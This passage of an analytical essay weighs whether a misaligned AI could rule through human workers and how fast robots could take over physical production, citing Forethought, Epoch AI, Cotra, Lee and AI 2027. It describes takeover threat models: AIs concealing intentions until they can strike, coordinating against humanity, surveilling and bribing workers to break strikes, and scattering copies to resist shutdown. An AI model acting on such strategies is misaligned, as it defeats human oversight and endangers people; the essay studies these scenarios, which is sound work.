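Luna has been a rather weak manager. One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. People at Andon Labs had to tell Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissing him, and they reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Luna also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront, and it lost the staff rota the day after opening. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* put the shop's early losses at about $13,000, and the shop had still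 not made a profit by August.

The shop's staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their wages and has said it would step in if the AI made an illegal or unethical decision. The AI therefore manages them with authority delegated by the lab. The shop has not tested whether they would keep obeying the AI if the lab told them to stop.

Two visitors from a hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was capable of making the sale but could not accept any form of payment, because nobody had given permission. In a small shop this is silly, and a phone call to the lab could have fixed it, but the same arrangement in a payment system or a power company would leave capable people idle until the AI came back.

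Neither the marketplace nor the shop tests whether an AI can talk an inexperienced person through unfamiliar manual work, such as repairing a high-voltage switch. Luna turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience, so its staff presumably already knew how to run a till. An experiment could test this by giving some novices an AI instructor and others a manual, then comparing their repairs. An AI that could hire only people who already had the skills would depend on them much more than one that could teach anybody.

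### Strikes, defections and the off switch

The obvious objection is that the people who do all the physical work could strike, switch sides or cut the power. Turchin thinks AI could rule without robots, but he also explains why its rule would be insecure. Unlike a human dictator, the AI would need electricity constantly, and it would run in a few data centres that enemies could bomb, sabotage or disconnect.

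Karnofsky agrees that the ability to unplug servers would make things harder for the AIs, but he is not very reassured by it. He expects them to behave well while their numbers grow and to act only when they have a real chance, as revolutionaries usually do. There might be warning signs, but civil wars have those too and still break out very quickly.

The first of the workers' two difficulties would be knowing that there is an AI to strike against. On RentAHuman they can't tell whether their employer is a person, and a power company engineer who receives a sensible work order has no particular reason to wonder who wrote it. The same cables serve the AI and the local hospital, so workers who refused to do anything that might help the AI would have to refuse nearly all their work.

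Even workers who knew they were working for an AI would have to act together to stop it. Suppose a power station has 100 operators and needs 60 to run. It stops if 41 walk out. An operator who walks out alone loses a salary while the station keeps running, so each has reason to wait until 40 others seem ready. An AI that read their messages could offer undecided workers a raise and move the organisers to another site. A successful strike would also leave the strikers' own families without heating.

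But people have overcome this sort of problem many times, including under governments with secret police. They may not need 41 operators either. A few engineers in the right places could do great damage, since they too can break a transformer much faster than anyone can replace it. Sabotage would help most if the resisters knew where the AI was running, and least if the AI had copies all over the world and they could be sure of stopping it only by wrecking the grid everyone depends on.

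The outcome also depends on what other AI systems do. Karnofsky supposes that AIs across the world, including those that people are relying on for help, would coordinate against humanity. Workers trying to organise would then have few tools they could trust. Their chances look a good deal better if some AIs stay loyal, because those AIs could trace the suspicious payments, warn the engineers and help to run the replacement systems. Karnofsky assumes the coordination in order to see what would follow, and his post gives no reason to expect it.

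### Cameras and earpieces

In their *Asterisk* conversation, Cotra asked Lee about an extreme case of rule through workers, in which a thousand people doing unskilled work keep an AI population going. The workers would wear cameras on their heads and earpieces through which the AI could direct them. They would do the peripheral jobs in highly automated industries, and the AI would supply the knowledge that specialists in chip factories now have.

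If AI could talk workers through skilled jobs over an earpiece, those workers would lose much of their bargaining power. Chip engineers are hard to replace or bully because so few people know the job, but someone who only follows spoken instructions could be replaced overnight.

Lee granted that an AI could in theory run a society this way, but he thought it would take far more than a thousand people, and that they would have to be scattered across the world. If the AI needed something from a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be at that mine. He also said, "I don't think the humans in that scenario would put up with that."

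He gave no reason, and there are arguments against his view. Warehouse workers already get directions to the next shelf through headsets, and drivers follow directions from their phones. Luna's employees took jobs under an AI manager. All of these people can quit, however, and the law protects them while they stay. People may also accept instructions from a machine for eight hours a day without accepting that it will decide everything. But many people in history have lived under rulers they had no say in choosing, and most of them still worked.

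Cotra pointed out that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small number of willing defectors, or people acting under threat, might be enough. But each of them could seriously harm the AI by leaving. With a workforce of millions, no single resignation would matter, but the AI could not threaten every worker in person. It would need payrolls, managers, courts and police in every country where it had a mine or a power station, and the quickest way to get those would be through the governments and companies that already have them.

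## The case that machines will take over physical production within years

Some forecasters think that an AI that ruled through human workers would not need them for long. They expect that once AI can do most of the thinking in an economy, companies will put it to work on robotics, and the robots will build more robots and robot factories. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen and how fast. Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of very advanced AI, called it a rough research note and warned that the group was less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

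In an industrial explosion, physical production grows faster and faster once robots and factories can build more robots and factories. The term is modelled on "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research. Forethought thinks the incentives to start an industrial explosion will be huge, because cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and because rival states will want the weapons it could produce. Forethought also expects that the faster the explosion, the sooner AI could overthrow humanity, since many routes to takeover depend on new infrastructure that AI controls.

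### From instructed workers to factories without workers

The explosion begins with AI-directed human labour, which needs no new robots. Workers wear phones or other sensors, and the AI watches what they do, advises each worker in real time, and uses what it has learned to reorganise whole factories. Cotra described much the same arrangement to Lee, with cameras and earpieces, but here employers would adopt it to raise output.

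Forethought estimates that AI directing human workers could increase physical output about tenfold. In its estimate, better instructions would double output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one. Better-run organisations would triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. Multiplying these gains gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. A forum version of the piece, *The industrial explosion*, adds that the gain could come within a few years.

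These factors probably overlap. Top firms hire better workers, so part of the threefold gain is the twofold gain counted again. They may also own better machines, which advice can't supply, and twice as many workers sharing the same lathes won't make twice as many parts. If the factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise to 4.5 times its current level. That would still be a very large increase, but more of the remaining growth would have to come from robots.

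At this point the economy would still need people, at least for manual work, and AI would depend on that work as much as ever. Forethought expects a great many people to do physical jobs because their thinking is no longer useful.

However, people can only work so efficiently, and Forethought expects demand to continue past that limit. Robots take over more and more tasks until people do only what they are unusually good at, and eventually nothing. Factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the whole set can reproduce even if no single robot can copy itself. Many early robots might be humanoid because most equipment is designed for human bodies, but later ones could take other forms. In the last stage, very small machines do the building, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones.

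Forethought expects AI to automate thinking before physical work. Thinking jobs, especially in AI research, cover a narrower range of tasks than physical jobs. Documents and meeting notes already contain plenty of data on how people do them, whereas someone has to pay to collect data on how a pipefitter moves. The work also takes place entirely on computers, so deliveries don't delay it.

Physical automation should also go more slowly once it has started. The computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes between one and four years to double in efficiency. Robots also take longer to copy than software. A company that trains a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company that designed a perfect humanoid robot would need years to manufacture millions.

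### How long the first doubling would take

The doubling time is how long it takes for the number of robots and other actuators in the world to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought makes two estimates of what the doubling time would be if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies, but physical technology stayed as it is today.

One treats industry as a factory that makes factories. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, all of it in the form of new factories and machines, it reproduces itself in a year. The doubling time is therefore the value of the capital divided by the value it adds each year. For American manufacturing in 2022, using data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, this comes to:

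$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

Forethought prints these amounts as billions. They must be trillions, because manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an American economy that was worth roughly $26 trillion in 2022. The slip doesn't affect the answer, since the units cancel. (Forethought's summary table also has the fractions for both estimates upside down, but the calculations have them the right way up.)

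Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. It could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build, and because the calculation omits human labour, which is roughly half the total cost. Forethought thinks that running the factories day and night would more than make up for the labour, and that very capable AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. Its final estimate is about one year or less.

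Without that last factor, the answer stays at about two years. The calculation also assumes that factories stop making food, medicine and family cars and only build more factories, which nobody would want for long. Mines and power stations would have to multiply too, and they generally need more capital than factories do for each dollar of output.

Even if a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the stock would still double in about 2.1 years. Replacements would take $0.54 trillion of the output, and the remaining $2.06 trillion would add about 38% to the stock. New factories can help build the next ones, so the growth would compound at that rate.

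Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) also concludes from standard data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This is weaker support than it looks, because Forethought thanks Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, for helping to suggest the capital method.

The other estimate asks how soon a humanoid robot would earn back what it cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought multiplies this by 3 because a robot can work around the clock, and by 2 because the AI would direct it as well as the most productive people direct themselves. The robot therefore does $240,000 worth of work a year. Commercial humanoids cost between $30,000 and $150,000 to make, so Forethought takes $100,000 as a round figure:

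$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Forethought considers this too simple. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, which the maker normally spreads over about ten years. If robots doubled every year, each generation would need new factories whose cost would have to be recovered in one year, so the factory cost per robot would rise tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, it would rise fivefold. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory cost, it would then become $500,000, about what the robot would earn in those two years. Doubling in five months would also require building factories in weeks, when they now take one or two years.

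These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then assumes that half the cost of a robot is the cost of human thinking, which AI would supply almost free. This brings the estimate back down to about a year or less. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on the capital method.

The robot's earnings depend heavily on how well it works. One that worked at half a person's speed for twelve hours a day would do $30,000 worth of work a year and take more than three years to repay $100,000, before any correction for factories. If it wore out sooner than that, it would never pay for itself. Human wages are also an unreliable guide to what the millionth robot would earn, because once robots are plentiful, other machines and materials will be scarcer than labor, and additional labor will be worth less.

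Forethought gives inconsistent estimates of how long the first doubling might take, with "on the order of a year" in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. It points out that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong. Two years therefore seems a reasonable central guess, and a one-year doubling would require AI management to be as valuable as Forethought hopes.

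### From a million robots to a billion

If the world had a million capable robots and their number doubled every year, it would have about a billion after ten years, because ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024.

Manufacturers usually get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought reasons that if robots become twice as easy to make, their number will grow twice as fast. It had no trustworthy figures for robots, so it looked at other industries. In the economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings of production. In the chemical industry, this can take from one to ten doublings. Forethought expects the cost of robots to halve after one to five doublings.

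If the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three take a year each, the next three six months each, the next three take three months each, and the tenth takes about six weeks. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125, or about 5.4 years. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Time for the first doubling | No speeding up | Doubling time halves after every 5 doublings | After every 3 | After every 1 |
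|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 20 years | 15 years | 10.8 years | 4 years |

All these figures start from a million robots that can already do nearly everything a manual worker can. The doubling estimates don't include the time needed to reach that point.

If the first doubling takes one year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, even an infinite number of doublings would take only six years, so something must stop the process. Forethought estimates the speed limit from biology. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Forethought concludes that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks. It calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body.

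A shortage of one important component could slow everything down much earlier, as Forethought acknowledges. If robots doubled every year while electrical transformers doubled every three, then after ten years there would be a thousand times as many robots but only ten times as many transformers. Robots could help make transformers, but overall growth would then depend on how fast the transformer industry could expand, and the price of a humanoid would no longer matter much.

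In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimate how quickly ordinary human managers could expand robot production if demand exploded at the end of 2027. They leave out robots building robots. Starting from perhaps 200,000 humanoids a year, they think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030, a doubling every six to eight months, if suppliers rapidly expand output of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. They regard 1.5 to 3 million a year as clearly achievable, though even that requires a doubling every nine to twelve months.

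A doubling time of about a year is quite believable for a new industry with eager customers. Robot makers can grow this fast because they are small and can buy steel, motors and electricity from existing suppliers. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers, whom the world could easily spare. By the time there were a billion robots, steel and electricity production would have to grow too.

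If annual production reached 10 million at the end of 2030 and kept doubling every year, cumulative production would pass a billion around the beginning of 2037, which is later than most enthusiasts expect but still within years.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI, yet they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. Their forecast is compatible with the early years of a robot boom, because an industry that started at a thousandth of the economy and doubled every year would add little to GDP growth for several years. In its eighth year, it would raise growth above 10% even if nothing else in the economy grew. If Moll and Imas are right, the boom must start late or slow down well before it reaches a billion robots.

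### Cotra's milestones

Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, offers a way to measure how far this has gone. She imagines removing all the people from an industry and asks how much its output would fall. In farming it would fall by 100%, because the ploughs and combine harvesters would just sit there. She defines three thresholds:

- An industry reaches adequacy when removing the people would cut output by less than 100%, so that the machines can limp along by themselves.
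- It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people.
- It reaches supremacy when removing the people would raise output. Chess is already like this, since a human partner costs money and adds nothing to a chess computer's play.

The share of output lost without machines and the share lost without people don't have to add up to 100%. Cotra thinks farmers would lose well over 90% of their yields without modern machinery, but the machinery is still not adequate, because it would produce nothing without farmers.

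She applies the thresholds to AI research and to the whole AI production stack. In April 2026 she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and that if companies replaced all their researchers with AI agents, progress would stop within weeks. She would not have been very surprised to be wrong. She argues that nobody will notice when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company will hand over its research to machines that can only just do it.

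Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an analysis of AI's progress in software engineering ("SWE"), gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, meaning she thinks each is as likely as not to have happened by then. The analysis's own dates for similar milestones are early 2031 and late 2034, though the later milestone also requires parity in everything that helps to win wars.

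Cotra's medians therefore allow about two and a half years for robots to catch up with researchers. Redwood Research notes that the gap between two medians generally overstates the wait, because each date has some chance of being very late and these chances add up. An industry must also reach adequacy, the point where it can run at all without people, before it reaches parity, so Cotra's median for an adequate production stack can be no later than mid-2032.

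This is somewhat bolder than what Cotra wrote in January. In Planned Obsolescence, she said a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten, or by early 2036. She repeated the ten-year forecast in June, in her conversation with Lee, and explained that she was assuming companies would automate the physical stack in parallel with the software, while AI became much more intelligent overall.

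In Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough, because the industry is not heavily regulated and likes new technology. AI companies could also buy or build any part of the supply chain that was slow to automate. She told Lee that they are already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of their chips, and that it isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she foresees. Lee agreed that more chip factories would be profitable, but doubted that routine human labour was what held them back.

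Chip factories have an obvious reason to automate, but it is less clear why all the quarries and parts suppliers they depend on would automate at the same time. When Cotra and Lee discussed this, Cotra's answer was general-purpose robots. If one robot can learn many jobs, nobody has to design a special machine for each obscure supplier. Her forecast therefore depends on the robots being versatile as well as numerous.

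Supremacy in AI production would go far beyond self-sufficiency. The forum copy of Planned Obsolescence's milestones post says that people would then be "worse than useless" at any physical goal that an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Every country would rely on an automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

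*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents this case as a dated scenario. AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far surpass people. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones where robot factories can be built without the usual bureaucracy. The leading AI company converts car plants to make robots, and forecasts put production at a million robots a month by mid-year, counting vehicles and factory equipment as well as humanoids.

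In one of the scenario's two endings, nobody slows down, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030, after the robot economy no longer needs human workers. Heninger's argument that an AI would doom itself by killing its electricians does not apply, because these AIs wait until they have replaced them. The AIs can build the robots openly, with human help, because people want the growth and are afraid of losing to the other country.

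A million robots a month is much faster than Epoch AI's researchers thought likely. Denain and Rivière consider 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible at the end of 2030, about two and a half years later than in the scenario. The comparison is inexact because they count only humanoids and assume that people are in charge. Even so, the scenario depends on superhuman planning saving a great deal of time in construction and parts supply.

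Kokotajlo and colleagues later added that, when they published, 2027 was their most likely year and their median dates were somewhat later. Their forecasts for software have since moved later and then earlier again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post that Kokotajlo co-wrote, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather do its research with AI and no human researchers than with the world's best researchers and no AI. They also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

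They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI may be responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the real world five months ahead of their scenario. AI also improved faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. In early March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that a new model had already reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

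These surprises concern software and office work. They are good evidence that the forecast's predictions about cognitive work are on schedule or early, but they matter to its predictions about physical production only if skill at thinking leads quickly to skill with machines. The scenario evidently rests on the assumption that it does. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for delaying superintelligence by agreement between the American and Chinese governments, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Yet even in that slower future, only 8% of Americans are still in paid work by the mid-2030s.

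### From thinking to physical skill

Present AI systems learn from enormous amounts of data, and the internet contains very little about physical details such as how hard to turn a particular valve. People who expect a fast transition think this will soon stop mattering. In the forum copy of the milestones post, Planned Obsolescence predicts that automated AI research will produce systems that learn new skills, including mining, chip-making and robot control, from orders of magnitude less data. The remaining work would mainly be making enough actuators and putting AI in enough places. Kokotajlo similarly told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI research is fully automated (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

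The tacit knowledge of chip engineers is a hard test for this idea. In a discussion with Cotra, Lee thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left only the machines and the textbooks. Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on much of that knowledge, because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

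Robots would have one large advantage over human apprentices. When a person learns to align a machine, the skill stays with that person, but a company can copy what one robot has learned to every other robot of the same model. Ten thousand hours of practice would take one robot more than a year, but a thousand robots could complete it in ten hours if the practice can run in parallel and someone pays for the damage.

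Cotra also argues from the history of software. Programmers first automated narrow intellectual tasks such as arithmetic and chess, using a different method for each. Then systems trained on a very broad range of text learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same path. She sees self-driving cars as a halfway stage because they cope with a wide range of conditions but can only drive. The weakness of the analogy is that people had already written the text for other reasons, whereas a robot company has to make most of its training data.

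The direct evidence on robots is thinner. Cotra cites a 2025 advance by Google DeepMind in general-purpose robotics, including videos of robots adapting to slight changes in their surroundings. She also considers it important that researchers have begun training robots by imitation and by trial and error in physical settings. Denain and Rivière add that good software often makes up for poor hardware, and mention that the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers. These examples support Cotra's view that software limits robots more than hardware does, but they don't show a robot learning an unfamiliar trade in an afternoon.

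Some of the strongest evidence about present AI suggests that machines could be slow to take over physical production. Redwood Research found in the spring of 2026 that AI systems could complete software projects that would take a person months, when they could check the results easily and cheaply. The AI writes tests, attempts a solution and revises it when tests fail. The AI's judgement in less clear-cut cases was much worse and was improving more slowly, and the author thought that good judgement in one field did not carry over very well to others.

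Physical work is usually expensive to check. A program that fails a test costs almost nothing, but a bad weld ruins a pipe, and a chip factory may not discover a mistake for weeks. Simulation can reduce the expense where engineers understand the physics well enough to model it. Redwood Research estimated that, at the rate of progress it then saw, AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts. The November estimates suggest that progress has since sped up, which supports Cotra's case, although they come from AI research rather than physical work.

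Kokotajlo expects a software breakthrough in which AI makes huge advances using a fixed supply of computing power and data. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that there was only a 10% to 20% chance of this happening over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects robots to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027. A good laundry robot next year would therefore fit both forecasts.

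A more informative test would give successive AI models the same robot body and an unfamiliar job, and measure how much practice each one needs. If the practice needed falls a hundredfold as the models improve, the short gap Cotra expects between automated research and automated production will look realistic. If it hardly falls, companies will have to collect data for each trade separately, and the doublings will start much later. Cotra told Lee that she would push back her forecast for robots if general-purpose robotics were "totally stagnant" over the next couple of years.

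## The case that physical work will need people for decades

A robot can work well for years without becoming common. Around 2020, Timothy B. Lee visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carry lunch at four miles an hour. They worked, people found them useful, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. In June 2026, in a debate with Cotra about how soon AI could do without people, he reported that Starship was far bigger but its robots were still not everywhere. He wasn't sure exactly why, since the hardware had needed no major breakthrough, but he suspected that the robots took too much engineering and upkeep for the thin profit on each delivery.

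Lee thinks self-sufficient AI could plausibly arrive in 20 years at the earliest, and he puts the chance of that at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, while Cotra's is ten or less, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never arrives. He described this as a strong intuition from years of writing about robots. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair. Most of his 50 years must therefore be the time it takes to develop the prototype.

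Driverless taxis have also been slow to spread. Lee recalled that ten years ago the software of Waymo, the leading American operator, already handled 99% of cases correctly. People found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which meant making a hundredth as many mistakes. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that he first heard a talk about a self-driving car in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's taxis in 2012. In mid-2026, when Waymo had permission to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, he took one there. It dropped him at the wrong place after he had spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

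These examples are suggestive, but both businesses had handicaps that a robot in a chip factory would not have. A taxi company has to satisfy city authorities, and its cars can kill passers-by. A delivery company can't charge much for carrying food across a campus.

### The last 1% of the job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand production. Suppose a mine needs 100 workers and machines take over 99% of the work. The mine then needs only one worker, but if it grows a hundredfold, it needs 100 again and would stop without them.

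In many factories, people do a small, simple part of the work. Lee pointed out that a simple robot bolted to the floor can often do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid can, if someone puts a box of parts beside it. The remaining tasks are too scattered for one person to fill a full-time job with them, so Lee expected an AI to need far more than a thousand people. He did not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

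Brooks finds a lot of people behind machines that look independent. Waymo has customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to shut a door that a passenger left open. A delivery robot, he writes, involves at least three people per delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. (The first two would be there for a human courier as well, so the robot has replaced the courier with a share of an operator.)

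The weakness in this argument is that the remaining 1% could shrink. Specialised machines leave odd jobs behind because each machine does one thing, but a versatile enough robot could do those jobs too. Lee accepts this, and thinks the automated share could reach 100% after a decade or so if humanoids could take on a growing share of the workforce's jobs.

### Wear and repair

With the right inputs, a human body works for 10 to 30 years and heals its own cuts. Lee contrasts this with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. Nobody will buy a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn down, even if it moves skillfully.

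The number of technicians needed depends heavily on how often robots break down. If each robot breaks down once a week and takes a technician two hours to fix, one technician can look after 20 robots, so a billion robots need 50 million technicians. If each breaks down only once a year, about a million technicians would be enough.

Understanding AI (2026), Lee's own publication, has collected real faults of this kind. The American company Agility Robotics found that some of its robots had begun to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and after thousands of steps, crouching would pull a cable loose and standing up would push it back in. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can carry light boxes for 5 to 15 minutes and then needs about 10 minutes to cool. An earlier version lasted five minutes at most and then sat idle for half an hour or more.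 Unitree builds its robots to be cheap, so other makers may have less trouble with heat.

If robots could repair other robots, two hours of repair work a week would be a trivial burden, since they can work nights. Something would still have to make the new motors. Lee conceded that an AI needing only a thousand bodies could get by with humanoids that broke down weekly, but objected that an AI civilisation would need vastly more. At that scale the price of parts would matter a lot, but the shortage of technicians would matter only while robots were too clumsy to do the technicians' job.

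### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. If AI becomes capable enough within ten years, which Lee would not find surprising, she thinks many humanoids might already be available for it to control, because production is growing. She also thinks AI might bypass humanoids by inventing small, self-copying, partly biological machines. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades.

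Some people who build factory robots agree with her about the software. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) reports that Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research and now head of the industrial startup Arda, believes existing factory arms are precise enough for 90% of tasks and lack only the software. A conventional automated line takes half a year to build and is useless once the shape of a part changes, while a factory can retrain a person in a day. But McGrew also agrees with Lee that factories don't need humanoids.

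The best evidence for Cotra came in the autumn of 2026 from a general-purpose AI model rather than one built for robots. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and people soon found that it could steer a robot arm by using camera images to choose where the gripper should go. XDOF, a robotics company, tested it on 16 tasks for two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each, and it succeeded 19.6% of the time. Two months later its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 41.2% of the time on the same tasks, according to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI had done in this test before. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.

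Better software roughly doubled the success rate in two months, which is hard to explain if the robots' bodies were the main limit. But a robot that fails three times in five is still no use to an employer. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, adds that the September model had to pause for seconds to plan its next movement. Williams also reports that the model is far too large to run on board a robot, which would need a smaller model of its own in case the connection dropped. These are computing limits, though, which tend to ease faster than limits on motors and gears.

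### What a hand can feel

Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the problem lies in the robots' hands and in how companies train them. He calls the idea that humanoids will match people at manual work within decades "pure fantasy thinking". He has founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. His current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes for investors with the firms he criticises.

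The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation and convey shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons register stretch and force. Brooks illustrates the value of this sensing with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after the researchers have numbed her fingertips, the task takes her about four times as long. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles the next one into position before lighting it.

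Robot companies mostly collect visual data. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up, and its rival Figure also trains its robots on video of people at work. These recordings show where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed. Other developers have people steer the robot by remote control, but those people feel little of what the robot touches. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, estimates that this method is precise to between one and three centimetres, which is more than enough for folding towels.

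Brooks expects more data of the same kind to fail. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech partly because telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and with images and text partly because people had long known how to record and transmit them. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch, and a learning system can't extract information that its inputs leave out.

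One reader of the essay replied that a robot doesn't have to feel what people feel, because it could use infrared, ultrasound or other signals instead. In the debate between Cotra and Lee, the moderator, Clara Collier, mentioned a similar argument about self-driving cars, which use radar and lasers to make up for poor eyesight. Brooks told the reader that he was "not arguing against any of those solutions", only against relying on ordinary cameras, so his claim is much narrower than his title.

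Another reader pointed out that machines mastered language from text alone, although sceptics had said they never would because words refer to things the machines have never encountered. But the reader also noted that the internet has far less material on dexterity than on language.

The woman in the match experiment did light the match, so the experiment doesn't show that the job is impossible without touch. A robot that worked at a quarter of human speed for all 168 hours of a week would do slightly more than a person does in 40 hours, if it didn't need charging or repairs. Tasks where cameras can't help at all are harder for a robot without touch. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects and pulling out the right one.

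Astra's early results fit his argument rather well. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that it put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the piece is harder because the robot has to detect that the piece has caught on the edge and nudge it gently, whereas dropping a block requires only a rough idea of where the bowl is.

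Lee suggested that very cheap, reliable humanoids with bad hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Brooks predicted in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and he hopes to see them by 2040. Even 2040 is more than 30 years before Lee's median estimate.

### How fast factories could make robots

If somebody did produce a capable robot, how long would it take to make a lot of them? Denain and Rivière of Epoch AI began their April 2026 study with what factories made in 2025:

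| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière distrust the six-month figure because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easy, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide, because people buy them for inspection and security work and Chinese makers have cut prices to more than 90% below those of the American company Boston Dynamics.

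Denain and Rivière then examined what happens when demand for a complicated product suddenly surges. American fighter plane output was growing 1.25-fold a year before the country entered the Second World War, and mobilisation raised this to 2.8-fold. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 1.32-fold to 1.91-fold a year. They conclude that a shock typically multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Some of their own cases fall outside this range, at 4.65 for American synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, and only about 1.2 for the small piloted drones used in Ukraine.

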